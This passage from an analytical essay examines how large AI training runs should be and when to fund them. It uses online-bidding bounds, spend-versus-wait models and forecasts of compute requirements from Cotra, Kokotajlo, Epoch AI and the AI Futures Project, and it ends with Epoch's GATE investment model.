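If each bid is r times the last, the bids add up to r²/(r − 1) times the threshold in the worst case and r/ln r times on average. Basiak, Bienkowski and colleagues (2026) prove in *Pure Tail Constraints for Online Problems* that for r between 2 and e, no strategy can lower the average without raising the worst case. The two formulas also apply to larger steps.

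| Each run is larger by a factor of | Worst-case total cost, as a multiple of the threshold | Average total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| 2.72 | 4.3 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 5.3 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 11.1 | 4.3 |

Steps between twofold and fourfold cost about the same on average, while tenfold steps cost about 50% more than doublings. Basiak and colleagues use a log-uniformly distributed threshold to prove that the average cannot be beaten. The hard case for the bidder therefore matches the belief of a developer who has no idea of the threshold's order of magnitude.

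Larger steps save time because they require fewer runs. Covering ten orders of magnitude takes 10 tenfold runs, 17 fourfold runs or 33 doublings. If each run occupies a team for most of a year, fourfold steps look like a reasonable compromise.

A good forecast of the threshold can help. Degryse and colleagues design bids that use a prediction without relying on it completely. By their formula, a player who accepts an expected cost of up to four times the threshold when the prediction is wrong can reduce that cost to about 1.2 times the threshold when the prediction is exactly right. Estimates of the compute requirement that span 22 orders of magnitude, like Cotra's, are too wide to be much use as predictions.

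Online bidding requires the player to continue until a bid succeeds, so it leaves out the most important choice in the worked example, which is whether to give up. Being able to stop changes the best size for a developer's last run. After the $100 billion run fails, eight tenfold steps remain, and one more dollar added to a run of size w has an expected gain of V/(w × ln 10⁸), or V/(18.4w). With a $10 trillion prize, this gain falls below a dollar once w passes about $540 billion. A run of that size has an expected net gain of about $375 billion, compared with $250 billion for a $1 trillion run. The full step to $1 trillion is worth taking if the only alternative is to stop, but spending the last few hundred billion dollars loses money on average.

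### Spending now or waiting

Besides paying or stopping, the two choices considered so far, the developer can wait. Cotton-Barratt compares spending one more dollar on a problem today with keeping it to spend in a year. He takes the view of a single funder and assumes that if waiting one year does not help, waiting longer will not either.

Let z be the total spent so far and let k/z be the extra chance of success from one more dollar. For the log-uniform belief, k is one divided by the natural logarithm of how many times larger the effort might need to be. If having the solution a year earlier is worth B, spending the dollar now has an expected benefit of kB/z. Keeping it for a year earns interest of i. The two are equal when

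z = kB/i

His example uses an interest rate of 3% and k = 1/15, which roughly corresponds to estimating a 50% chance of success before total effort grows a thousandfold. The optimal cumulative spending is then about 2.2 times the solution's annual benefit. For an estimated two-thirds chance of success before effort grows a hundredfold, he says it is about four times the annual benefit, though his formula gives nearly five.

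If the benefit continues forever, B/i is the present value of the prize, so this is the stopping rule in another form. At 3%, a $10 trillion prize corresponds to $300 billion a year. For a $1 billion start with ten steps ahead, the formula gives a best total of about $600 billion, close to the $540 billion for the best last run.

The result changes greatly when research gets cheaper. Cotton-Barratt notes that i should include changes in the cost of research, but his example leaves them out. Suppose that better algorithms and chips together make training six times as efficient each year. A dollar kept for a year grows to $1.03, and work that would have cost a dollar then costs 17 cents. That leaves 86 cents, so waiting a year earns 86% instead of 3%. With k = 1/15, the best total falls from 2.2 years of benefit to about four weeks.

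If the cost of a given training run falls sixfold a year, it falls tenfold in about 15 months (1.29 years). A developer considering a $10 billion run could therefore wait 15 months and buy the same effective compute for $1 billion. Paying now costs an extra $9 billion and brings any benefit forward by 1.29 years. If the run has a 10% chance of producing transformative AI, the expected gain is 10% of 1.29 years of benefit, so paying now is worthwhile if transformative AI would be worth more than about $70 billion a year.

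Larger runs need a larger benefit to justify buying them immediately. Paying $100 billion now instead of $10 billion later requires a benefit of about $630 billion a year, and the $1 trillion run requires $5.6 trillion a year. A developer that expects $300 billion a year should buy the $10 billion run immediately. If that run fails, the developer should wait to buy the next one until its price falls to about $10 billion.

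Under these assumptions, the stopping point is temporary. The $10 trillion run, which isn't worth its cost at today's prices, would cost $1 trillion after 15 months and $10 billion after just under four years. The best plan is therefore roughly one tenfold step every 15 months, at $10 billion each, rather than scaling up to $1 trillion and then stopping for good. This assumes that efficiency improves at the same rate whether or not anyone spends. If much of the improvement comes from experiments on large computers, costs will fall more slowly when everyone waits.

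Sixfold a year may be too fast. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) collects three estimates of progress from algorithms alone, which range from about threefold to fourfold a year. Slower progress makes waiting less attractive. At threefold, a tenfold saving takes 25 months, and paying $10 billion now requires a benefit of only about $43 billion a year.

Waiting to start a very long computation can even bring the result sooner. Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues worked this out for astronomers with a fixed budget in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999). If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, a calculation that would take more than 26 months on today's machine finishes earlier if its owner waits and buys a faster machine. A calculation that would take 41 months finishes three months earlier if its owner waits a year.

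Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) applied the idea to AI in *The longest training run* and concluded that runs longer than 14 or 15 months would finish after runs that started later with better hardware and algorithms. The limit is one divided by the continuous rate of improvement, so if improvement is sixfold a year, the limit is less than seven months. Starting later always delays the result of a run shorter than the limit, and most training runs are shorter.

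### Other people's spending

A single funder who waits loses only time. When others are working on the same problem, an extra dollar mostly brings forward a solution somebody would have found anyway. Cotton-Barratt estimates the value of that dollar as pB/(R × ln(y/z)), where B is the annual benefit of a solution, R is the world's annual spending on the problem, z is total spending so far, and p is the chance of success by the time total spending reaches y. For nuclear fusion, he guesses annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1 trillion, and an even chance of success before total spending has grown a hundredfold. Each extra dollar is then worth about $22 to society. If the world were already spending $100 billion a year, it would be worth about $1.

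A firm that wants the prize for itself also has to consider whether a rival will win it first. Waiting 15 months saves the developer $9 billion on its $10 billion run. If that run has a 10% chance of winning $10 trillion, the attempt is worth $1 trillion on average, so a risk of just under 1% that a rival will take the step first and keep the prize cancels the saving. Society loses nothing when an equally careful rival wins, so competition can push firms to buy runs that would be better value a year later.

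### When the method may be wrong

A failed run can mean that the problem needs more compute or that the developer used the wrong method. Every calculation so far assumes the first explanation. Nicholas Wu studies this ambiguity in *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (2026). One of his examples is a computer scientist who doesn't know which architecture would produce artificial general intelligence, or at what scale.

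In Wu's model, a person trying to solve a problem can pay a fixed cost at any time to come up with a new approach. Each approach is independently valid or flawed, and the person cannot tell which. Work on a valid approach can succeed at any moment, at a rate that depends on whether the problem is easy or hard, while work on a flawed one never succeeds. The person divides limited effort among the approaches and wants to succeed as early as possible.

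If the person knows how hard the problem is, the best policy is to work on one approach up to a fixed amount of effort, drop it for good, and start another. That amount is larger when starting a new approach takes more effort and smaller when valid approaches give results quickly.

When the difficulty is unknown, abandoned approaches become worth revisiting. Suppose the first approach fails and the person moves on to a second, which also fails. The second failure suggests that the problem is hard, so the first failure counts less against the first approach, and the probability that it is valid goes up. A new approach now looks less promising than it did before. The person therefore returns to the first approach and works on both before looking for a third. In one of Wu's numerical examples, they spend 1.06 units of time on each approach alone, then a further 0.13 units on the two together.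 The effort they put into every approach before looking for another rises with the number of failures.

This gives some support to developers who go back to an old method with more compute. But the model leaves out tenfold increases in the price of a run, which affect whether another run is worthwhile. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a developer's current method can produce transformative AI at all. Every method that can work needs the same compute, with the usual ten equally likely steps above $1 billion. The runs at $10 billion and $100 billion have failed. A $1 trillion run of the current method now has a 5.6% chance of success and an expected gain of about $560 billion, so it is not worth its cost.

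Suppose an untried method is independent of the first and has the same 50% chance of being sound. Running it at $100 billion succeeds if the first method was flawed, the new one is sound, and $100 billion is enough. The chance of that is also 5.6%, so the expected gain is the same $560 billion for a tenth of the price, and the run is well worth making. This comparison leaves out the cost of finding the new method. The run would also be less attractive if the two methods were similar, because the first method's failure would then be evidence against the new one.

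People who fund the search may want to try more approaches than those who carry it out. Wu also considers an entrepreneur who is backed by an investor and receives only a share of the reward. Because the entrepreneur bears the whole cost of thinking up new approaches, they try too few and stay with each for too long. An AI company whose researchers are in that position would scale its existing method further than its investors would like.

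How long the search should go on depends on what "hard" means. Wu finds that if hard problems are impossible, the person should stop looking for new approaches after trying a certain maximum number. If hard problems are only slow to solve, the person should never stop looking for new approaches, even if they would not have started had they known the problem was hard. After enough effort without success, the most likely explanation is that all the approaches so far were flawed, and failures of flawed approaches are not evidence of how hard the problem is. The person's opinion of the problem therefore drifts back to what it was at the start, when a new approach seemed worth looking for.

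That persistence is possible because a new approach always costs the same. A developer cannot persist in the same way by making its runs larger, because each step up costs ten times as much as the last. But it could reasonably keep testing new methods at $10 billion or $100 billion long after giving up on the $1 trillion run.

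## Forecasters' estimates of how much compute is needed

The worked examples so far gave each tenfold increase in compute a 5% or 10% chance of success, mostly because those numbers are easy to work with. Several forecasters have published estimates detailed enough to use instead. Cotra's is the most detailed, and most later ones either revise it or argue against it.

### Cotra's six anchors

Cotra considered six hypotheses about how much compute it would take to train a transformative model with 2020 methods. She gave each hypothesis a probability distribution, then combined the distributions, weighting each by how plausible she found its hypothesis.

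| Anchor | What sets the compute requirement | Median (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A thousand times what a brain computes by age 32 | 10²⁷ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | A brain-sized network that learns from seconds or minutes of experience at a time | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | A network with about as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | Between short and medium | 10% |
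| Medium-horizon network | The same network as above, learning from hours or days at a time | Between short and long | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | The same network, learning from months or years at a time | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Everything that animal brains have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than any anchor suggests | Unknown | 10% |

The lifetime anchor assumes that a machine could learn roughly as efficiently as a child. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, a brain performs about 10²⁴ in 32 years. Cotra raised the median by a factor of a thousand, which she calls somewhat arbitrary, because the models of the day learned far more slowly than people. GPT-3 had been trained on about 100 lifetimes' worth of text, and AlphaStar had played StarCraft for 10,000 lifetimes.

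The three network anchors carry 65% of the weight. All three assume a model that performs 10¹⁶ operations per second of experience. Judging by the networks of 2020, such a model would have around 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters, slightly fewer than the brain has synapses. The anchors differ only in the effective horizon, the H in Cotra's formula. A model that answers customer service calls can learn from one sentence at a time, because whether a reply is good rarely depends on how the call ends. A model that has to pick up new skills by itself might need months of experience before anyone could tell whether it had become better at learning. Cotra thought the long horizon was the natural default but that researchers could probably shorten it by splitting up tasks or rewarding intermediate progress, so she gave the medium horizon the most weight.

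For the evolution anchor, Ajeya Cotra multiplied the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons by the number of operations per second performed by all nervous systems at a typical moment. She assumed the average ancestor was something like a nematode worm. With 10²¹ worms each performing 10,000 operations per second, the total is about 10⁴¹ operations.

Cotra set the weights from the top down, starting with a 90% probability that the compute in the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough. Her main reason was that AlphaStar's entire training run used less computation than evolution did in one second, yet produced far more than a primitive jellyfish. She then put 80% on the long-horizon network's compute or less being enough, and divided that 80% among the five hypotheses that require the least compute. She admits that the division depends on intuitions that differ from person to person,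 and that she could see someone else saying a third instead of 80%.

### The cut for runs that nobody had bought

Some of these curves put probability on amounts of compute that companies could easily afford in 2020. Cotra's "efficient markets" argument is that if a transformative model were that cheap, somebody would already have trained one, or would at least be making a great deal of money from something close to it. She therefore set the probability to zero below 10²³ FLOP, the size of AlphaStar's run, and left it unchanged above 10²⁷. Between those points, the share she kept rises evenly with each order of magnitude, reaching half at 10²⁵. This removed about 30% of the lifetime curve, about 10% of the short-horizon curve and less than 5% of each of the others.

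The cut treats it as evidence that companies had not paid for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP, but this is informative only if they would have recognised a good bet. At AlphaStar's price per operation, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would have cost about $10 million. For a prize of $300 billion, the rule pV > C justifies spending that much on a chance of success of about 0.003%. It seems much more likely that large technology companies were not making this calculation than that all of them had considered the matter and put the chance below 0.003%, so the cut looks too strong for 2020.

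Later training runs are better evidence for the same conclusion. By 2023, the largest run had used about 10²⁵ FLOP, with better algorithms than those of 2020, and the resulting model was not transformative.

### From weights to steps

There are 18 tenfold steps between 10²³ and 10⁴¹ FLOP, so spreading 90% evenly over them gives 5 percentage points each. This is slightly high, because part of the evolution curve lies above 10⁴¹ FLOP.

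Cotra published probability curves but did not list the probability for each order of magnitude. Those probabilities can be roughly reconstructed from her medians and weights if each curve is assumed to be bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of five orders of magnitude for the lifetime and evolution anchors and four for the rest. The assumed medians are 10³³ for the genome anchor and 3 × 10³⁴ for the medium-horizon network. Under these assumptions, her cut removes 35% of the lifetime curve and 8% of the short-horizon curve, close to the shares she reports. The mixture has a median of about 10³⁵, which also agrees with hers.

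| Step (FLOP, with 2020 methods) | Chance judged in advance | Chance if all smaller runs fail |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ | 1% | 1% |
| 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ | 3% | 3% |
| 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ | 5% | 5% |
| 10³¹ to 10³² | 6% | 8% |
| 10³³ to 10³⁴ | 7% | 11% |
| 10³⁵ to 10³⁶ | 7% | 13% |
| 10³⁷ to 10³⁸ | 6% | 14% |
| 10³⁹ to 10⁴⁰ | 4% | 14% |

The chance per step rises gently to a peak of about 7% between 10³³ and 10³⁵ FLOP. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, it never doubles from one step to the next, while the cost rises tenfold, so a developer with Cotra's beliefs would find each step worse value than the one before.

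The range of figures that Cotra found understandable affects the chances in the table more than the shape of the curve does. Using a third, the lower figure she found understandable, instead of 80% would cut most of those chances by more than half.

### Twelve more orders of magnitude

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write the "AI 2027" scenario, thought that Cotra's curve put too much probability on very large compute requirements. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), he imagines that all computers became a trillion times faster in 2016. DeepMind would then have trained its StarCraft player with 10³⁵ FLOP instead of 10²³, and every graduate student would have had a trillion times more compute for experiments. He asks how likely it is that somebody would have built transformative AI by the end of 2020.

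Kokotajlo sketched five projects that would fit a budget of 10³⁵ FLOP. The first was a game-playing network the size of a human brain, trained on all of the roughly 30,000 games on Steam. The second was a language model with 10¹⁷ parameters, run as many copies that divide up tasks and check each other's work. The third was a rerun of evolution in a simulated world, which would have to be a million times more efficient than nature to stay within the budget. The last two were automated engineering design using far more detailed simulations, and a search through simulated brains. Kokotajlo thought each project would probably work. He put the chance that at least one would at 90%, or 99% if he ignored the possibility that he was missing something.

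Cotra's median is also about 10³⁵, so her answer to the same question is 50%. Over 12 steps, her answer averages about 4 percentage points per step and Kokotajlo's averages 7.5. Paul Christiano, a technical adviser on Cotra's report, answered 70%, or about 6 points per step. He thought there was a 90% chance that this much compute would be enough in principle, and an 80% chance that researchers would learn to use it in time. Kokotajlo later lowered his answer to 80%.

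Critics complained that the five sketches describe what goes into each project but not what would come out of it. One critic had a more specific objection to the simulated brains. The same kind of search on a worm with 302 neurons would take about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which cost around $3 at the time, yet the critic knew of nobody who had produced a convincing simulated worm that way. Kokotajlo replied that worms might be unusually hard to copy, because their genes could specify each neuron individually. He conceded that simulating brains was the least promising of the five projects.

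The argument concerns the twelfth additional order of magnitude of compute, but a developer can buy only the next one or two. Someone could agree that 10³⁵ FLOP is enough and still think that the first six orders of magnitude are very unlikely to be. Kokotajlo replied that this would be an oddly shaped probability distribution. A person who gives 80% to the first 12 orders of magnitude but only 20% to the first six must give the later six an average of 10 percentage points each, and then very little to the thirteenth. They would need a good reason to think that 11 orders of magnitude are much more likely to be needed than 13. This is a fair point against anyone who claims not to know the order of magnitude required, but it is weaker against someone with a specific reason to expect a large requirement, such as a belief in long horizons.

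### Epoch AI's Direct Approach

Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, proposed estimating how much compute it would take to train a language model whose writing an expert could not tell from a human's. They offered this method, which does not draw on biology, as an alternative to Cotra's model. They objected that Cotra's model has many free variables, spreads its estimate over more than 20 orders of magnitude, and gives no intermediate milestones against which it could be tested.

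A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Its loss measures how badly it predicts real text. Some of the loss is unavoidable, because people are not perfectly predictable. The rest, Δ, equals the average evidence per token that an ideal judge would have for distinguishing the model's text from real text. If Δ is in natural-logarithm units, that judge needs about 1.8/Δ tokens to become 90% confident. Human judges need more tokens, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply this number by a "slowdown factor".

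A scaling law, a formula fitted to the losses of many trained models, relates Δ to training compute. Under this law, Δ falls by about 30% for each tenfold increase in compute. An ideal judge would need only about seven tokens to tell the output of Chinchilla, a DeepMind model trained with about 6 × 10²³ FLOP, from human writing. With a slowdown factor of 53, a human expert would need nearly 400.

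Epoch AI used this method in a forecasting model. Its staff guessed that a transformative model would have to fool an expert for between 2,000 and 222,000 tokens, a range that includes the length of a typical scientific paper. With the same slowdown factor, the middle of that range corresponds to about 10³⁵ FLOP.

That figure is meant as an upper bound. A model that writes papers indistinguishable from a scientist's must be about as competent as the scientist, but a model can also be competent without being indistinguishable from a human, as Go programs are. Epoch AI therefore moved every estimate two-sevenths of the way towards 10²⁵ FLOP on a logarithmic scale, which lowers the median to about 10³² FLOP. This assumes the algorithms of 2023. The equivalent with 2020 algorithms is about 3 × 10³³ FLOP, if algorithms improved threefold a year in between.

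The result is less precise than the mathematics makes it look. Since ten times more compute reduces Δ by only 30%, fooling the judge for ten times as long takes six and a half more orders of magnitude of compute. The guess about the number of tokens spans a factor of about 100, which translates to 13 orders of magnitude of compute. The slowdown factor, which nobody had measured, adds almost as much uncertainty. Together, the two give an 80% range of about 18 orders of magnitude for the upper bound, so Barnett and Besiroglu's complaint about Cotra's spread also applies to their own estimate. They proposed ways to narrow that range, such as timing volunteers trying to spot machine-written text and checking the method on chess and Go, where the compute that proved sufficient is known.

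After Epoch AI's adjustment, the chance per additional order of magnitude of compute is about 3% just above 10²⁵ FLOP and peaks at about 8% near 10³² FLOP. These rough calculations use Epoch's central inputs and leave out uncertainty about the scaling law; including it would flatten the curve.

The method also handles failed runs differently. Someone who has just seen a run of 10²⁵ FLOP fall well short should doubt that slightly more would be enough, so Barnett and Besiroglu didn't want to remove only the probability below the largest run and leave the rest unchanged. In their model, the chance of success each year grows with the size of the largest run. In Epoch AI's version, the yearly rate is proportional to compute to the power of 0.3, so a tenfold larger run doubles it. A year without success at 10²⁵ FLOP is then strong evidence that 2 × 10²⁵ wouldn't be enough, but very weak evidence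 that 10³⁰ wouldn't be.

The model gave a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030 and an 85% chance by 2050 once it included projections of spending, chips and algorithms. It also gave a 10% chance that the necessary compute would be available by 2025.

### Whether the anchors carry any information

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, rejected Cotra's whole method. He saw no reason to estimate how much compute engineers will need from the computation done by brains or by evolution, since engineers will build AI differently. He also expected new paradigms, which a smooth rate of algorithmic progress could not represent. Astral Codex Ten's review of the dispute, *Biological Anchors*, includes one of his challenges, to play Go at a professional level with 2006 technology and 8 to 16 times the compute of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a world champion in 2016.

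The challenge is a good one, but much of its force comes from treating a decade of algorithmic progress as worth only eight to sixteen times more compute. That is three or four doublings, about what Cotra's rate of algorithmic progress implies. If progress is threefold a year, a decade is worth a factor of about 59,000. Playing Go with 2006 methods and 59,000 times AlphaGo's compute is still hard to picture, but it is not obviously absurd.

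Holden Karnofsky defended Cotra's work in Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, calling it the best available method for a best guess. In a follow-up for sceptics, he argued that it is better at setting bounds on the date than at pinpointing it. This weaker claim is enough for estimating the chance per step. If the anchors give no information about where the requirement lies, but evolution shows that about 10⁴¹ FLOP would probably be enough, the log-uniform distribution still gives 5 points per step. Cotra's weights only change that to 3 points in some places and 7 in others. Someone who rejects the upper bound as well can use Davidson's rule, which gave a similar answer for the next step.

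Astral Codex Ten revisited the argument in 2026 and found that the exact choice of anchors had hardly mattered. The most plausible anchor, a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days, is near the middle, so removing all the others barely changes the expected date. The chance per step changes more. With 90% of the weight on the medium-horizon curve, the highest chance for any step rises from 7% to 9%, while the chance for the step from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP falls from 3% to 2%. The other anchors mostly add probability to the cheaper steps, which are the ones a developer can afford.

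The retrospective also argues that the short-horizon anchor is now ruled out, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds and are increasingly able to do those that take hours. This seems to confuse two kinds of horizon. Cotra's is the amount of experience needed to judge whether a change made during training is an improvement, while recent measurements track how long a task a finished model can complete. If models trained mainly to predict the next token can do tasks that take people hours, that looks more like evidence for short training horizons than against them.

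According to the retrospective, no new paradigm of the kind Yudkowsky expected had appeared by 2026. But he had also argued that transformative AI would arrive before Cotra's date, either because deep learning would succeed quickly or because someone would find a replacement for it, and the first possibility now looks right.

### The price of each step

Most of the error in Cotra's forecast came from her low estimate of algorithmic progress. Astral Codex Ten compares her inputs with Epoch AI's measurements for 2020 to 2025 and finds that her estimates of compute prices and spending were close. She estimated algorithmic progress at 30% a year, but the measured rate was 200%. Her estimate was based mainly on a task that was already easy, and progress is much faster on hard tasks at the frontier. Together with some smaller errors in the same direction, this led her model to imply that effective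 compute would grow 3.6-fold a year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold.

Starting from GPT-3's 3 × 10²³ FLOP in 2020, growth of 3.6-fold a year reaches 2 × 10²⁶ by 2025, and growth of 10.7-fold reaches 4 × 10²⁸. Both figures are the equivalent compute using 2020 methods. In the reconstruction above, the first path covers about 2% of Cotra's probability and the second about 10%. If both end without success, the next tenfold increase has a 2.5% chance of success on the first path and 5% on the second, because faster progress has brought developers to a range where her distribution puts more probability on each tenfold increase.

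A tenfold increase in spending on a given date still buys one step, with the same chance of success. An error in the assumed rate of progress mainly changes the step's price. For example, the step from 10³⁰ to 10³¹ FLOP has about a 7% chance of success if all smaller runs have failed. After five years of progress at 30% a year, the larger run would need 2.7 × 10³⁰ actual operations. At the price Cotra forecast for 2025, that would cost about $700 billion, which only a prize of more than $10 trillion would justify. After five years at 200% a year, the same step would need 4 × 10²⁸ operations and cost about $11 billion, so a prize of $160 billion would be enough. The marginal return is 65 times higher for the same chance of success.

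The error also made the case for waiting look much weaker, since at 30% a year, algorithmic progress alone would take about nine years to match a tenfold increase in compute.

Cotra's model could have made this clear to its users. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, later pointed out that the model treated important inputs such as algorithmic progress as single numbers when they should have been distributions. Its wide curve for the compute requirement made it look cautious, but the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. When John Crox put Epoch AI's measured rates into Davidson's later version of the model, it produced a date of 2030.

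### Forecasts made in 2026

Cotra has changed her estimate several times. Her median for transformative AI was 2050 in the original report and, according to Hadshar, 2040 by 2022. She later told 80,000 Hours that AI better than the top human experts at any job done remotely would probably arrive in the early 2030s.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, uses a model to forecast when an Automated Coder will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

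The model sets the level of effective compute at which the Automated Coder arrives without using a biological anchor. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe three ways to set this level, by extrapolating the length of coding tasks that AI can complete, the revenue of AI companies, or how much AI speeds up programmers. They prefer the last. In August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated that AI doubled programmers' speed, that the gain above normal speed was doubling every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up. The gain would then have to grow from 1 to 19 times normal speed, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and leads to May 2028. At 10.7-fold a year, effective compute would grow by less than two orders of magnitude in that time.

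The same conversion works for their full forecasts. Kokotajlo put 40% of his probability between January and November 2027, Halstead put 40% between January 2027 and January 2029, and Lifland put 40% between June 2027 and January 2030. At the historical pace, these come to about 45, 20 and 15 percentage points per step. However, an Automated Coder is an easier target than transformative AI. The forecasters also expect progress to speed up, which would spread the same probability over more steps.

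Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues shortened their forecasts again in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). The evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues worked out that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. They now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. If effective compute grows at twice its historical pace until then, it will cover a little over two steps, which works out to a chance of 15% to 28% per step.

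Those percentages are several times higher than Cotra's, but they don't measure the effect of a bigger training budget alone. In the AI Futures Project's model, much of the progress comes from AI systems that improve software. A company that only multiplied its training budget by ten would gain one order of magnitude of effective compute, without the faster research that makes the forecast timeline so short.

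The superforecasters from the 2022 tournament are at the other extreme. Hadshar reports that Cotra's model gives a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070 when it uses the superforecasters' forecasts of spending, prices and algorithms. When asked directly, they gave a 3.75% chance. If the whole difference came from the compute requirement, they would be giving each order of magnitude about a ninth of the chance Cotra gives it, or half a percentage point. Some of the difference must have another cause, since they also gave a 13% chance of artificial general intelligence by 2070 and apparently doubted that it would make the economy grow by 15% in a year.

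| Forecast | Chance per tenfold step, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | About 0.5 |
| Cotra, average up to 10⁴¹ FLOP | 5 |
| Christiano, average over 12 steps | 6 |
| Cotra, at the peak | 7 |
| Kokotajlo's original answer, average over 12 steps | 7.5 |
| Epoch AI's Direct Approach, at the peak | 8 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 15–28 |

The agreement in the middle of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because the forecasters have influenced one another. Christiano advised Cotra, Kokotajlo commented on a draft of Epoch AI's model, and Davidson commented on Barnett and Besiroglu's paper. Also, almost any forecast that spreads its probability over 12 to 20 orders of magnitude will average between 5 and 8 percentage points per order of magnitude, whatever the reasoning behind it.

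Nobody can directly check the forecast chances per step until a run succeeds, and even then there will be only one success to compare them with. Shorter-term forecasts can be checked, and they have mostly underestimated progress. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. This is a reason to give the bottom row of the table more weight than the top one, although skill at predicting the next 18 months may not carry over to predicting a threshold that nobody has seen.

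The choice of row affects the date more than the stopping point. Going from half a point to 28 points multiplies the expected gain from a run by 56, which raises the stopping point by less than two orders of magnitude of compute.

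## Economic models of how much to invest

The calculations so far assume that a developer receives a single payoff once a training run is large enough. Economic models of automation usually assume that the gains arrive gradually, as AI takes over one task after another. In these models, a run that falls short of the full requirement still earns something, and economists can calculate the best level of investment for the whole economy.

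Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues (2025) at Epoch AI built the most detailed of these models, GATE (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous). In the model, investment buys effective compute, compute automates tasks, automation raises output, and part of the extra output pays for more investment. A "social planner", an imaginary decision-maker who wants the typical household to be as well off as possible over time, chooses how much to invest each year.

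### From investment to automated tasks

Each year the planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital such as buildings and machines, computing hardware, research on chips, and research on algorithms. Better algorithms improve all existing hardware, while better chips improve only new purchases. Hardware loses 30% of its capacity a year. Expanding quickly is expensive because new chip factories take about two years to build. With the default settings, doubling the world's compute in one year costs ten times the normal price of the chips.

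The planner uses some of this compute to train models. The share of tasks that AI can do, f, depends on the effective compute C of the largest training run:

- f = f₀ if C is below T/10^Δ
- f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × log₁₀(C × 10^Δ/T)/Δ if C is between T/10^Δ and T
- f = 1 if C is above T

Here f₀ is the share of tasks already automated at the start, and T is the effective compute needed to automate every task. Δ, the "FLOP gap", is the number of orders of magnitude of effective compute between when automation starts to spread and when it is complete. Within the gap, f rises linearly with the logarithm of effective compute, so each tenfold increase automates an equal share of tasks. As Δ approaches zero, the function approaches Cotton-Barratt's single threshold.

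By default, f₀ is 10% and T is 10^36.5 FLOP. The largest training run at the start of 2025 is 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 10.8 orders of magnitude below T. The gap is 55% of that distance, or about six orders of magnitude. Automation therefore starts to spread at about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, and each tenfold increase in compute after that automates about 15% of all tasks.

The default for T is a rough central estimate from Cotra's report, but it is higher than her median of about 10³⁵ FLOP. Her median also assumes the algorithms of 2020, whereas GATE measures effective compute relative to those of 2025. If algorithms improved threefold a year over that period, GATE's T is almost four orders of magnitude above her median when both are measured on the same algorithms. Some of that difference is reasonable, because automating every task is harder than transforming the economy. Users can set T anywhere from 10³³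 to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

The remaining compute runs the trained models as "digital workers". Extra running compute can also make up for a smaller training run. By default, a model that uses 100 times more compute to do a task performs as if its training run had been ten times larger, and this works up to a factor of 100,000. A training run of about 10²⁸ FLOP could therefore start to automate new tasks, though each task would take a very large amount of compute.

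In GATE, each additional equal share of tasks automated adds more output than the last. The model treats tasks as complements, so the tasks that still need people limit total output. The table shows how output would grow under GATE's default settings if digital workers were plentiful, all displaced workers moved to the remaining tasks, and the stock of ordinary capital stayed fixed. Output is then proportional to (1 − f)^−1.65, where f is the share of tasks automated.

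| Tenfold steps into the gap | Tasks automated | World output, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 1.0 |
| 1 | 25% | 1.4 |
| 2 | 40% | 2.0 |
| 3 | 55% | 3.2 |
| 4 | 71% | 6.3 |
| 5 | 86% | 21 |

Each step adds more output than the one before, but always less than five times as much, while its compute costs ten times as much at a given date. The return per dollar therefore falls from step to step, though more slowly than when each step is a bet on one fixed prize. The last stretch could be an exception, because it removes the human bottleneck altogether.

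### An optimal investment of $25 trillion

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that GATE's planner would have invested $25 trillion in AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. It would invest this much because the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, and much of that would go to AI under full automation. If all of it did, an extra $25 trillion would pay for itself by bringing full automation forward by six months.

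This sum covers all investment in AI, including chip factories, data centres, research, and the hardware that runs finished models for users. It is more than 100 times Cotra's ceiling of roughly $210 billion, which covers only a single training run. It would also buy less compute than its size suggests, because GATE includes the costs of rapid expansion. When hardware spending is already high in the model, 100 times as much money buys only three or four times as much new hardware.

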